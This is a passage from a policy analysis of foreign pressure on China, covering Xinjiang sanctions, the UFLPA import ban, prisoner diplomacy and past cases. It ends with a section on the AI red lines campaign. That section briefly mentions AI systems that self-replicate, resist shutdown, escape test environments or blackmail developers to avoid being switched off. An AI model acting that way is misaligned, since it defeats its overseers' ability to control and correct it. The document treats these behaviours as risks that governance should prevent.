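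Other companies learned from this, and most of those operating in China stopped publishing statements about Xinjiang, according to *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Some quietly kept moving their supply chains out of the region, so the campaign could still influence what they bought but lost their public support. Staying quiet did not always protect companies. In February 2025 China put PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, on its list of "unreliable entities" because it had avoided Xinjiang cotton.

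### A tribunal and an Olympic boycott

No court would hear the campaigners' case, so the World Uyghur Congress, an exile organisation, asked the British barrister Geoffrey Nice to set up the London tribunal. Beijing refused to take part. After hearing dozens of witnesses, the Uyghur Tribunal concluded in December 2021 that China had committed crimes against humanity, and that it had also committed genocide through measures to prevent births rather than through mass killing. The judgment had no legal force. The OHCHR assessment the next year was more cautious and did not mention genocide.

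Also in December 2021, the United States announced that it would send no officials to the Beijing Winter Olympics in February. Britain, Canada, Australia and a few others joined this diplomatic boycott, but their athletes still competed. At the opening ceremony, a Uyghur skier helped light the Olympic flame. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended and obtained an invitation for the High Commissioner for Human Rights to visit Xinjiang. In ChinaFile's *China’s Vulnerability to International Pressure on Human Rights Practices*, an extract from his memoir, former Human Rights Watch head Kenneth Roth complains that the invitation delayed her report and led to a stage-managed tour.

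The Olympics gave foreigners more leverage over China in 1993, when it was still bidding to host them, than in December 2021. By then China had already been awarded the Games, and a diplomatic boycott could not take them away.

### How the American import ban works

The most powerful measure was the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act (UFLPA), which Congress passed almost unanimously in December 2021 and which came into force in June 2022. The United States had banned goods made with forced labour since 1930 but hardly enforced the ban until 2015. Officials also normally needed evidence about particular goods or producers, which is very hard to get in Xinjiang, where workers cannot speak freely to inspectors.

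The new law reverses the burden of proof. Customs officers presume that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang involved forced labour, so the ban covers a shirt sewn in Vietnam if its cotton grew in Xinjiang. They presume the same about goods from companies on the Entity List, a government blacklist of firms that buy materials from Xinjiang or help the authorities move Uyghur workers elsewhere.

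*New Compliance Tools*, a guide by trade lawyers (McAllister, Akers and colleagues, 2026), describes two ways an importer can respond. It can show that the goods have no link to Xinjiang or a listed company, or it can accept the link and request an exception. An exception requires "clear and convincing evidence" that nobody was forced to work, which is close to impossible to provide without free access to the workers. A request can fail because documents from a single supplier are missing. The importer has 30 days to answer when customs officers only suspect a link. Once they have established one, they exclude the goods, and the importer has 180 days to export them, destroy them or protest. Customs laboratories can test isotopes, natural variants of chemical elements, to check where a material came from.

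When nobody can investigate Xinjiang, China benefits at the UN, but the lack of independent evidence counts against its goods at American ports. Unlike the MFN threat, the law also doesn't depend on a decision every summer that companies could lobby a president to reverse. But its effect depends on enforcement, and the figures in the table raise doubts about how strong that is. The customs data come from Capstone's *Plenty of Downside for Investors from a Trade Tool Trump Hasn’t Used*, and the average value is calculated from the other two columns.

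| US fiscal year (October to September) | Shipments stopped | Total value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (from June) | 2,335 | $471 million | $202,000 |
| 2023 | 10,855 | $1,420 million | $131,000 |
| 2024 | 11,307 | $1,762 million | $156,000 |
| 2025 | 11,382 | $167 million | $15,000 |
| 2026 (first months) | 5,650 | $112 million | $20,000 |

By this count, officers stopped as many shipments in 2025 as in 2024, but the goods were worth less than a tenth as much. McAllister and colleagues report that from October 2024 to April 2026, the most recent period with figures, customs stopped 17,651 shipments worth $295 million and refused entry to 10,959 of them. Electronics made up more than half the value.

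The number of shipments stopped is a poor guide to enforcement. The customs agency now counts each item it stops separately instead of grouping goods that arrive together, and The Wire China's *Has Trump Shelved the Uyghur Forced Labor Law?* notes that it is unclear how the agency applied this method to earlier years. The agency's website first showed 14 shipments for July 2025, then 184 after a reporter asked about the figure. The fall in the shipments' value is more reliable because the Wall Street Journal found a similar drop by calendar year. JD Supra's *UFLPA Enforcement* reports that the Journal's figures fell from $1.40 billion in 2024 to $183 million in 2025.

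A fall in value could mean that importers now obey the law, but that wouldn't explain why the number of stopped shipments also dropped for a time in the spring of 2025, since companies did not suddenly change their supply chains then. DeLauro and Krishnamoorthi (2025), writing with other House Democrats, suspected that the customs agency had diverted staff to Trump's new tariffs. They also pointed out that Marco Rubio, who had sponsored the import ban as a senator, had cut about 80 percent of the staff in the State Department's human rights bureau. The customs agency told critics that the law was still a priority.

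After adding no names for eighteen months, the administration put 43 companies on the UFLPA Entity List on 31 July 2026, bringing the total to 187 (Thompson Hine, *DHS Updates UFLPA Entity List with 43 Additional Chinese Companies*, 2026). In October it added the genomics company BGI and two related firms (Newsroom America). China criticised the July additions and blacklisted six American companies in response (Lawler, *China responds to expanded UFLPA Entity List*, 2026). Members of Congress from both parties still want more listings, and their September letter mentions hundreds that await approval (Office of Rep. Chris Smith, 2026).

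### What the ban did to trade

American companies changed what they bought. In March 2023, customs began holding vinyl flooring suspected of containing plastic from Xinjiang, and American imports of such flooring fell by 48 percent from the year before. Xinjiang's share of the world's capacity to make polysilicon, the main material in solar panels, fell from about 41 percent in 2021 to about 25 percent in 2025. CSIS, which collected these figures, wants stricter enforcement and so has some interest in showing that the law works. But the changes are large, and they occurred in the products customs officers were checking.

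The BBC tested tomato paste in countries with and without such a law. In Britain and the EU, it found paste labelled as Italian that contained tomatoes from Xinjiang. It found no Chinese tomatoes in the Italian paste it tested in the United States. The samples were small, but they suggest that suppliers sent the Xinjiang tomatoes to countries that would not block them.

Other goods have followed the same route. In a 2023 survey, 45 percent of companies that had a shipment stopped said they had re-exported it to another country. Xinjiang's exports to the EU rose by a third in 2022, according to Roth, while its exports to the United States fell sharply. The biggest Chinese solar panel makers set up separate production lines that use non-Chinese polysilicon for the American market, so they can keep using Xinjiang material in panels sold elsewhere.

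Chinese companies have nevertheless lost money. One state-owned plastics producer in Xinjiang saw its operating income fall by 18 percent in 2022, 28 percent in 2023 and 19 percent in 2024. In March 2025 Ma Xingrui, then the region's party secretary, publicly called the sanctions "one of the biggest challenges in the region's development". Chinese leaders rarely admit that foreign sanctions hurt, but Ma may have wanted more money from Beijing. The state can support sanctioned companies. A 2024 study from the Centre for Economic Policy Research examined the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state conglomerate that runs farms, factories and prisons. After the United States sanctioned the Corps, its listed companies lost about $129 million in market value, but the Corps then received cheaper loans, lower taxes and larger subsidies.

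### Europe's slower law

Pressure on Xinjiang's exporters would be much stronger if Europe closed its market too. In November 2024, the EU adopted a Forced Labour Regulation that will ban the sale, import and export of products made with forced labour at any stage, but only from 14 December 2027. The European Commission adopted guidelines for companies in June 2026 and opened an online portal (Covington, *European Commission Publishes Forced Labour Regulation Guidelines*, 2026). Member states have until 14 December 2026 to tell the Commission what penalties they will impose (Linklaters, *EU Forced Labour Regulation key dates*).

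The European law applies to goods from anywhere and does not presume that those from Xinjiang involve forced labour, so the Commission, which handles cases outside the EU, will have to establish that somebody was forced to work. Roth calls a ban that applies only when someone finds forced labour an "ignorance-is-bliss approach". But the regulation lets officials rely on the facts available when a company or government withholds information. If the Commission uses that power readily, Beijing's secrecy could count against it in Europe as well.

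The United States is also pressing other countries to ban imports made with forced labour. In July 2026 it announced tariffs after investigating 60 economies for failing to adopt or enforce such a ban, according to Thompson Hine. Canada and Mexico already have bans. The tariffs may lead more governments to pass them, though a government that does so only to avoid a tariff has little reason to search cargo from China.

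### From attention to new procedures

The campaign did best on attention, one of Keck and Sikkink's five measures of influence. Within about three years the camps went from a story few people outside Central Asia had heard to a major issue between China and the West. The American government called the repression genocide in January 2021, and the Canadian, Dutch and British parliaments passed motions that did the same. The attention did not last. ChinaFile's *The Global Cost of Ignoring Xinjiang* observed in October 2026 that the energy of those years had largely faded.

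Beijing changed its account of the camps several times. According to the Danish newspaper article *Kinas undertrykkelse fortsætter* (Nielsen, 2026), the government first said the camps did not exist, then that they were necessary, and finally, in 2019, that they had closed. In August 2018 a Chinese official told a UN committee that there were no re-education centres. Two months later Xinjiang's government amended its regulations to authorise them under the name of vocational training centres.

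In the spiral model, a government moves towards accepting a norm when it stops denying an abuse and starts justifying it. Chinese officials justified the camps as a way to prevent terrorism and provide jobs, but they did not accept that detaining people without trial was wrong.

Most of the new procedures, such as the Entity List, the customs laboratories and the European portal, are outside China. They make companies trace their suppliers, which may also help workers in other countries. China itself ratified two conventions against forced labour in 2022, both from the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency. It had promised to work towards this in the frozen investment agreement. But it still denied that any forced labour existed in Xinjiang, so ratification was a tactical concession at most.

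### Had everyone "graduated"?

On 9 December 2019 Shohrat Zakir, the head of Xinjiang's government, announced that everyone in the training centres had "graduated" and found stable work. Independent observers could not check this at the time, but it turned out to be partly true. CSIS estimates that the number of people in detention fell by hundreds of thousands. The authorities also removed many checkpoints and cameras and let a small number of Uyghurs travel abroad.

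But many detainees did not go home. Courts sentenced some of them to terms in an expanded prison system, as Roth notes, while officials put others into forced labour, sometimes in distant provinces. Labour transfers are government programmes that move people from their villages to factories and farms. Beijing describes them as voluntary measures against poverty, and some workers may well want the wages, but hardly anyone can safely refuse an official's job offer where the police have detained people for praying. The government reported about three million transfers in 2023, more than in the previous year, though some people may have been counted more than once.

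Roth sees the shift away from the camps as a sign that Beijing was "feeling the heat". The timing fits, since Zakir spoke three weeks after the New York Times began publishing leaked documents and six days after the House of Representatives passed a bill on Xinjiang sanctions by 407 to 1. The authorities also changed the things outsiders could see most easily. Satellite images can show a watchtower or a checkpoint, but not that a prisoner received a fifteen-year sentence after an unfair trial. Prisons are also easier to defend than camps, because every country has them.

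There is at least as much reason to think the authorities were completing their own plan. Xinjiang has less than 2 percent of China's population but accounted for about a fifth of its arrests in 2017, before foreign governments had reacted to the camps. Chen Quanguo's reported timetable called for a return to near-normal conditions after three years, in 2019, and full stability after five. Labour transfers also began long before the campaign and kept growing after the American import ban. If Beijing had been giving in to pressure over forced labour, the transfers should have shrunk. CSIS considers it possible that the pressure made officials rely on them more.

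Outside pressure most likely affected when the change came and how visible the repression was. It probably had much less effect on the government's aim of making Uyghurs more obedient and more like the Han majority. Even a change in timing could have mattered a great deal to the people in the camps. If foreign attention brought forward the release of only one inmate in twenty, it helped many more people than all the prisoner releases of the MFN years.

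Outside attention may also have kept the repression from becoming worse, as Rian Thum, a historian of China and Islam, suggested to ChinaFile in early 2020. No evidence can settle this, because there is no comparable case without such attention.

### Xinjiang in 2026

Xinjiang's detention system is still enormous. In May 2026 a Financial Times investigation estimated that its facilities could hold about 627,000 people, which would make the system the largest in the world relative to population. Nobody knows how many people they actually hold. Chinese Human Rights Defenders, an activist network, studied cases from 2019 to 2024 and found that the average prison sentence for Uyghurs and Kazakhs in the region was 15 years, more than double the national average. Someone who began such a sentence in 2018 would be in prison until 2033.

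People who were never in a camp also face pressure to assimilate. Nielsen reports that some children in the same family can no longer talk to one another because they have learned different languages. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said in December 2025 that Xinjiang enjoys stability, economic growth and ethnic solidarity, but few outsiders can go there to check.

On policy, the fourth of the five measures, China has moved away from what campaigners wanted. On 12 March 2026 its legislature passed the Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress by 2,756 votes to 3, with 3 abstentions, according to Dawn's *China passes new ethnic minority law, prioritises Mandarin language*. The law took effect on 1 July. It requires teaching in Mandarin from preschool, directs officials and companies to display Chinese characters more prominently than minority scripts in public, and makes national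 identity part of official work with families.

*China's New Ethnic Unity Law*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, compares the new law with the 1984 law on regional autonomy. The older law provided for schooling in minority languages and warned against Han chauvinism, the belief that the Han majority is superior. The new law has no such warning. In practice the party had always limited minorities' autonomy, and it began moving towards assimilation at least as early as 2014, before the mass detentions. The new law's likely results had already appeared in Inner Mongolia. When officials there expanded teaching in Chinese in 2020, parents and pupils protested and boycotted classes, and the party then purged ethnic Mongolian officials it considered half-hearted.

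Officials say the law protects minorities. Xinhua's *China adopts law to promote ethnic unity and development* (2026) describes it as a foundation for "common prosperity" among the country's 56 ethnic groups. In China Daily's *China's law on ethnic affairs takes effect, bolsters legal basis* (2026), an academic at Xinjiang University says it promotes a common language while preserving each group's cultural roots. A common language can help people find work, and many countries require schools to teach one. But in Xinjiang the authorities have jailed people who promoted Uyghur language and culture, so parents who want their children taught in Uyghur have no safe way to object.

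The law may also make future campaigns harder through its effects inside China, as well as its reach abroad. Amnesty International warns that it could bring further criminal charges against people in China who document abuses or campaign for prisoners. The boomerang pattern depends on these people.

Nearly a decade of sanctions, import bans and UN statements did not stop China from extending its policy in Xinjiang to the whole country through the "ethnic unity" law. The campaign did not cause the law, which continues a policy older than the camps. *The Global Implications of China's "Ethnic Unity" Law* (Criner and Szadziewski, 2026) reports that in 2019 a Chinese diplomat, Jiang Duan, told an audience in Geneva that other countries could learn from the "experience in Xinjiang". China's National Ethnic Affairs Commission is now drafting a five-year plan to implement the law.

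## When has outside pressure on China worked?

Roth, the former head of Human Rights Watch, thinks campaigners have more influence over China than the record suggests. He argues that the Communist Party needs foreign approval because it has no free elections to show that people accept its rule. When other governments treat it as legitimate, it can suggest to its citizens that they should too. Roth takes Beijing's efforts to avoid criticism as a sign that criticism hurts it. Before the Human Rights Council voted on Xinjiang in October 2022, Xi Jinping reportedly phoned several heads of state to ask for their votes, according to the extract from Roth's memoir in ChinaFile.

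The phone calls are good evidence that Beijing expected a debate to harm it, but weak evidence that it would change its conduct to avoid one. A government can tolerate criticism, deflect it or give way, and it will usually choose whichever harms its interests least. For the party, offering loans and making phone calls is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up its control over Uyghurs. A government that goes to great lengths to deflect criticism may even be one that finds reform unusually hard to accept.

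Roth partly accepts this, since he says the aim is to keep up the pressure until repression does Beijing more harm than good. But he also wants campaigners to look for signs that Beijing feels the pressure. By that standard they could hardly ever fail, because an angry refusal would count as success, just as a concession would. A more useful test is whether officials gave up anything they wanted to keep, and for how long.

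### Names on a list

China has given way most often over individual prisoners. In 2002, around the time of a Chinese visit to President George W. Bush's ranch in Texas, it freed the Tibetan nun Ngawang Sangdrol, whom police had first arrested when she was 13. In October 2003, a few days before an EU delegation arrived, it freed Kang Yuchun, who had campaigned for a multiparty system. Human Rights Watch (2003) welcomed Kang's release but noted that the authorities had jailed nearly a dozen activists, lawyers and religious leaders in two months, a pattern it called a "revolving door". Wachman recounts that China released Wang Dan, a leader of the 1989 student protests, in 1993 while it was trying to join the world trade system, and that police detained him again in 1994, hours before the American commerce secretary landed in Beijing.

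John Kamm, an American businessman in Hong Kong, developed a quieter method. He first asked Chinese officials about a prisoner in 1990 and received his first written answers to a list of names in December 1994. In 1999 he founded the Dui Hua Foundation, which sends a ministry, court or provincial government a short list of prisoners, most of them unknown abroad, and asks what has happened to each one. To answer, officials have to contact the courts and prisons responsible, which then learn that foreigners know about the case. Kamm's *Of Dialogues and Prisoner Lists* (2023) cites evidence that officials pass the questions on even when they do not reply, and that courts occasionally act on them.

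In 25 years the foundation asked the Chinese authorities about 2,210 prisoners and received information on 1,070, according to Dui Hua (2024). It learned of shorter sentences, releases or better treatment for 294, about 13 percent of those it asked about. One was Liang Jiantian, the owner of a small printing shop, who was sentenced to life for illegal publishing, including material for the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. His name appeared on 20 lists. Courts reduced his sentence seven times, and he left prison in 2021. The authorities also answered 31 inquiries about Tenzin Delek Rinpoche, a Tibetan monk convicted over a series of explosions, but they refused him medical parole and he died in prison in 2015.

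In a survey it submitted to the US Congress in 2005, Dui Hua found that being on a list tripled a prisoner's chance of clemency. That figure probably overstates the effect of the lists, because the foundation chose whom to ask about, it hears more about those prisoners than about others, and Chinese courts routinely shorten sentences for good behaviour. Dui Hua also cites the lists of women in a Guangdong prison that it began sending in 2015. Fifty of the 82 women received some form of clemency, but the foundation's example of an early release dates from late 2014, before it sent any of those lists.

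According to the American magazine Inkstick, an independent study, *International Attention and the Treatment of Political Prisoners* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2021), found that foreign attention helps free Chinese political prisoners only if it comes early in a case, and that every form of pressure has become less effective over time. Early attention may work better because police can still drop a case without a court having to reverse itself.

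Quiet requests may also depend on public pressure. In *Making Sense of Human Rights Diplomacy*, Myrick and Weinstein studied an American campaign to free political prisoners. They found that publicity helped mainly by ending deadlock among American officials, who could then bargain in private and offer specific inducements. In the early 1990s the threat to China's tariff status gave Kamm's polite inquiries similar backing.

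That backing has largely gone. According to Kamm, no foreign government has recorded a written reply to a prisoner list since 2012. At one meeting, the list lay on the table while the leading Chinese official played video games on a phone. In 2013 Chinese diplomats accepted an American list only under intense pressure and said it would be the last. A senior Chinese official said that China no longer needed to make human rights concessions once it had escaped the post-1989 sanctions and joined the World Trade Organization. This account is second-hand, but it fits the timing and suggests that China made the earlier releases to get something it wanted. Beijing still accepts Dui Hua's own lists, though in the first part of 2024 the foundation sent nine and received only two replies.

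A direct request from an American president can still succeed. In May 2026 Donald Trump asked Xi to free Ezra Jin, the pastor of an underground Protestant church, whom police had detained the previous October. Jin reached Los Angeles on 4 July (Tang, 2026, *Pastor freed from prison in China weeks after Trump requested his release*). Trump had also promised to free Jimmy Lai, a 78-year-old Hong Kong newspaper publisher serving 20 years. In November he acknowledged that Xi had not agreed and said China felt great hatred towards Lai (Hindustan Times, 2026, *Trump casts doubt on Jimmy Lai’s release ahead of Xi meeting*). Lai is the best-known prisoner from Hong Kong's democracy movement, so releasing him would be a much more visible retreat.

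Many of the best-known prisoners whom China freed under foreign pressure went abroad, including Wei Jingsheng, Ngawang Sangdrol, the Uyghur businesswoman Rebiya Kadeer and Jin. Their release was an enormous gain for them and their families. But in the spiral model, tactical concessions matter because they give the opposition more room at home, and China avoided this by sending some of its most determined opponents into exile.

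### Two treaties, one of them ratified

China signed the UN covenant on economic and social rights in October 1997, two days before Jiang Zemin met Clinton in Washington, and the covenant on civil and political rights a year later. Foreign pressure probably secured both signatures, since European governments had made them one of their conditions for dropping their resolution in Geneva. China's conduct after signing depended much more on the contents of the treaties.

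China's legislature ratified the economic covenant in 2001, on the understanding that the right to form trade unions would apply only in line with Chinese law, which allows a single, party-controlled federation. The civil covenant protects free speech, independent associations and fair trials, and China still hasn't ratified it after 28 years. Chinese legal scholars have long recommended ratification, and in February 2013 more than a hundred academics, lawyers and journalists signed an open letter asking for it. The party refused these requests as well as those from outside China.

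### Women's rights in 2015

In March 2015, police detained five young feminists who planned to hand out stickers against sexual harassment on public transport. American and European officials called for their release, and some Chinese students and lawyers supported the women despite the risk. The detentions were awkward for Beijing because Xi was due to co-host a UN meeting on women's rights that September. Police released the five on bail after 37 days, which is normally the longest they can hold someone before prosecutors approve a formal arrest.

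Foreign attention probably mattered more than domestic support here, since few people in China could follow the case. The attention also came early, which is when Gruffydd-Jones found that it works. But the five remained criminal suspects for another year, and an organisation one of them ran in Hangzhou closed.

That December the legislature passed China's first national domestic violence law, which feminists, including some of the five, had long demanded. Gruffydd-Jones gives most of the credit to years of work by Chinese women's organisations. Their cause became much better known after Kim Lee, an American living in China, described her husband's violence on Weibo. The party's own women's federation also wanted a law, which made it safer for officials to support one.

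Foreigners contributed mainly ideas and money. The 1995 UN women's conference in Beijing brought together Chinese activists and foreign campaigners against domestic violence, and foreign foundations later paid for some of the Chinese activists' research and legal aid. The Dui Hua Foundation took a similar approach with judges. In February 2014 it held a conference on women in prison while China's highest court was still considering the case of Li Yan, who had been sentenced to death for killing her abusive husband. Two court officials told the foundation that the discussion of domestic violence had helped. The court ordered a retrial that June, and Li Yan received a suspended death sentence in 2015. Chinese lawyers and feminists had also campaigned for her, so the conference was only one of several influences.

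The government adopted one of the feminists' main demands in the same year that it treated five of them as criminals. A law against domestic violence was easier for it to accept than women organising protests without its permission.

### Fewer executions

China keeps its number of executions secret and probably still carries out more than any other country, but the total has fallen a great deal. Gruffydd-Jones reports a 75 percent decline in death penalty convictions between 2002 and 2013. An important step came in January 2007, when the Supreme People's Court took back from the provincial courts the power to review every death sentence.

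Gruffydd-Jones attributes the reform mainly to public anger over wrongful executions. In 2005 a man confessed to a rape and murder for which a court in Hebei province had executed Nie Shubin ten years earlier. Newspapers took up the story and lawyers demanded changes. Before the 2008 Olympics, Dui Hua gave a different explanation, calling the need to improve China's image for the Games "a major impetus" for reform.

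Both could be right about different parts of the change. The Olympics may help to explain why the court acted in 2007, but not why executions kept falling for years after the Games. By then, judges and legal scholars who wanted fewer death sentences controlled a review process. Public opinion was not consistently on their side, because many Chinese people support the death penalty and were outraged by wrongful convictions, not by executions in general.

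### From footbinding to ivory

Some of the clearest successes did not concern how the party treats its critics. Keck and Sikkink described the campaign against footbinding as a forerunner of modern transnational advocacy. Chinese reformers spread it through "natural foot" societies, whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. These promises addressed parents' main fear, that no one would marry a daughter with unbound feet. In Ding county, south-west of Beijing, the American sociologist Sidney Gamble found that almost all women born before 1890 had bound feet and that no girl born after 1919 did. But the campaigners had to persuade families, and the state had little reason to resist them, so footbinding is a weak guide to how a government will respond to campaigns against its own repression.

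The 1996 nuclear test ban is harder to dismiss, because China gave up something its military wanted. It had carried out 45 tests, compared with more than a thousand by the United States, and had more to learn from further tests. Its negotiators first demanded an exemption for "peaceful" explosions and tight limits on inspections. They eventually dropped their demand for the exemption. On inspections, the treaty requires approval from 30 of the 51 members of its executive council. China tested for the last time in July 1996 and signed in September.

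Much of the pressure came from countries without nuclear weapons, including developing countries whose friendship Beijing valued. Japan had also frozen most of its grant aid to China over the tests. Inside China, a small group of weapons scientists who had spent years meeting foreign colleagues could explain the treaty to their own government. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston sees the signature as a case of China accepting a military disadvantage for the sake of its image. The other four recognised nuclear powers accepted the same limit at the same time, which helped. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, which is not in force. American officials have accused China of carrying out small secret tests since it signed, which China denies.

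During the conflict in Darfur, in western Sudan, campaigners wanted China to press Sudan's government to end the killing of civilians by pro-government militias. China bought most of Sudan's oil and had protected its government at the UN. In spring 2007 the American actor Mia Farrow and other activists began to call the 2008 Beijing Games the "Genocide Olympics". China appointed a special envoy in May, and in July it voted for a large peacekeeping force, which it had helped persuade Sudan to accept. But Chinese diplomats had started to press Sudan privately in late 2006, so the campaign probably sped up a change that was already under way. The campaign had little lasting effect on China's relations with Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir. China received him with full honours in 2011, when the International Criminal Court wanted him for genocide.

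China ended its legal trade in ivory on the last day of 2017. Xi and President Obama had promised in 2015 to close their countries' markets, and African governments and conservation groups had spent years pressing them to do so. The basketball star Yao Ming had also told Chinese consumers where ivory came from. The price of raw ivory in China had fallen by well over half since 2014. The carving industry was too small to put up much resistance, and party leaders had no reason to fear that ivory campaigners would organise against them.

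### The cases compared

The table's entries for threat and cost are judgments about how Chinese leaders probably saw each demand.

| Case | Threat to party control | Support inside China | Who applied pressure | Cost of yielding | Did the change last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner releases | Low, especially if the prisoner left China | Little | Western governments, Dui Hua | Small | For many prisoners, though police rearrested some |
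| Economic and social covenant | Low, with union rights limited | Some legal scholars | Europe, United States | Small | Yes, ratified in 2001 |
| Civil and political covenant | High if ratified | Legal scholars, activists | Europe, United States | Small to sign, large to ratify | Signature only |
| Bail for five feminists | Moderate | Students, lawyers | Western governments, women's groups | Small | Partly; they stayed free but under suspicion |
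| Domestic violence law | Low | Women's groups, official women's federation | Mainly Chinese groups | Small | Yes |
| Fewer death sentences | Low | Judges, scholars, public anger over errors | Chinese lawyers and media, foreign critics | Moderate | Yes |
| End of footbinding | None; it began before the party existed | Reformers | Missionaries, Chinese societies | High for the first families | Yes |
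| Nuclear test ban | Low | Some weapons scientists | Non-nuclear states, Japan | Substantial | No confirmed test since 1996 |
| Pressure on Sudan | None | Little | Activists, Western governments | Small | No |
| Ivory ban | None | Conservationists, celebrities | Conservation groups, United States, African states | Small | Yes |

None of the lasting changes required the party to tolerate organised opponents. The demands that would have required this, over Tibet, the rights lawyers and the civil covenant, failed. Domestic support seems to have affected whether Beijing kept a concession more than whether it made one. Releasing prisoners and putting pressure on Sudan had little support in China, and Beijing lost interest in both once it had what it wanted. The nuclear test ban had only a few supporters in China but has lasted, perhaps because other nuclear powers also stopped testing.

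### Pushing the same way as internal forces

Andrew Nathan, an American political scientist, offered an explanation for such differences in *Human Rights in Chinese Foreign Policy* (1994). He argued that foreign pressure had been effective because it pushed "in the same direction as internal forces", which would have changed China more slowly without outside help. The domestic violence law, the ivory ban and the end of footbinding fit this explanation well. Gruffydd-Jones attributes to Nathan the stronger claim that pressure had worked only when internal forces pushed the same way. But Nathan also described China as a realist power that made concessions when it needed to influence other states, and this explains most prisoner releases without any internal force.

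Gruffydd-Jones objects that Nathan's explanation assumes foreign involvement doesn't change domestic opinion. His experiments on women's rights suggest that American criticism can reduce support for activists, so outsiders who join a popular cause may make it less popular.

These cases give Nathan only limited support, because they are mostly successes, and in a country of 1.4 billion people a researcher can nearly always find someone who wanted the change. A proper test would include demands that failed despite strong domestic support. The most important example is Hong Kong, where hundreds of thousands of people marched in 2019 and the US Congress passed a law to support them. Beijing responded in 2020 with the national security law. Domestic pressure has also worked without much foreign help. In 2003 the government abolished a system for detaining migrants after a public outcry over Sun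 Zhigang, a young designer whose detention by police led to his death. Roth himself credits the "blank paper" protests of 2022 with forcing Xi to abandon his zero-Covid policy.

Nathan (2020) later put more weight on what the party fears. He argued that China's leaders saw the people they were suppressing in Xinjiang and Hong Kong, along with lawyers and feminists, as threats to the regime's survival, and would not relent just to satisfy foreign critics. He expected activists to make progress more easily on disability rights, job discrimination and domestic violence. He also thought that quiet diplomacy had lost much of its promise as relations with Washington worsened, and he recommended consistent public criticism based on international law. Ezra Jin's release suggests that private requests can still help individuals, at least when one president asks another.

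The party's fears explain the record better than domestic support does, but this explanation predicts nothing if "threat to party control" covers every demand that Beijing has refused. The United States has pressed China for years to stop subsidising its high-technology companies. Ending the subsidies would not create an opposition party or free any dissidents, yet the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes them as non-negotiable for Chinese officials. The officials worry that without their own advanced technology they would always be open to industrial blackmail by the West. A narrower version of the explanation treats organised opposition and dependence on foreign rivals as separate fears. It fits both the subsidies and the human rights cases, and researchers could test it on demands whose outcome they do not yet know.

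## What do AI red lines campaigns ask of China, and how has it responded?

Nobody knows yet whether the campaign for AI red lines will succeed. Two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, published the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) in September 2025, as the UN General Assembly opened its yearly session. The *Global Call* urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026 and to enforce them. Unlike the human rights campaigns, it does not accuse China or anyone else of wrongdoing, and it would put the same limits on every country that develops advanced AI.

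More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland who later ran the UN's human rights office.

The Chinese signatories include Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu, also signed. So did the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Z.ai, a developer of large AI models. No leading American developer signed as an organisation, although some of their employees signed individually.

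These people are much closer to the government than the lawyers and exiles who supplied the human rights campaigns with evidence. Yao, Zeng and Xue help lead China's own AI safety institute, founded in February 2025, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI is an American institute that campaigns for an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. In 2023 Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, and the state-run Global Times published his remarks. By contrast, in 2013 police stopped Cao Shunli at Beijing airport on her way to a UN training course. Scientists this close to the government can explain the risks directly to officials, but they are unlikely to criticize those officials in public for doing too little.

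### What the campaign wants and when

The organisers give ten examples of possible red lines and leave the final list to scientists and diplomats. Six concern how people use AI, such as letting it decide on a nuclear launch, using it for mass surveillance or deploying weapons that kill without meaningful human control. The other four concern what an AI system can do. They would prohibit, for example, systems that copy or significantly improve themselves without permission, and systems that people could not shut down immediately after losing control of them.

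The organisers also want an international body, similar to the one that inspects nuclear facilities, to check AI systems from any company or country. Beijing may find such inspections harder to accept than the prohibitions, because foreign inspectors would need access to Chinese companies and perhaps to their most advanced models.

The campaign had hoped governments would endorse some red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and UN talks in Geneva would produce a fuller list in July. It then wanted, by the end of the year, either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by willing governments launching them. This plan was more modest than the call itself because it would have ended with the start of treaty talks rather than a working agreement.

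The organisers report six workshops and contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries up to mid-2026. Brazil, India, Japan and the EU were among those that sent representatives, but the organisers mention nobody from the Chinese government and no decision by any government to negotiate. By early December 2026, governments had neither agreed on red lines nor opened treaty talks, so the campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline.

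### Appeals from the UN

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, took up the demand on 7 September 2026 in *HRC63*, a speech to the Human Rights Council. He said that AI which escapes its test environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off is too powerful (Türk, 2026). At a minimum, he wanted the countries that host or supply AI companies to unite around "agreed red lines", with independent verification. In the same speech he called for an "urgent U-turn" on restrictions in Tibet and pressed China to investigate allegations of torture in Xinjiang. The appeal for red lines therefore came from the head of an office whose report on Xinjiang China rejects.

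António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, avoided that association. On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, he asked governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and on ways to verify risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) also reports that he renewed his appeal for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons.

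A framework for managing risks is a vaguer goal than a list of prohibitions, and governments could meet it without banning anything. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the new deadline.

### What Chinese leaders have said

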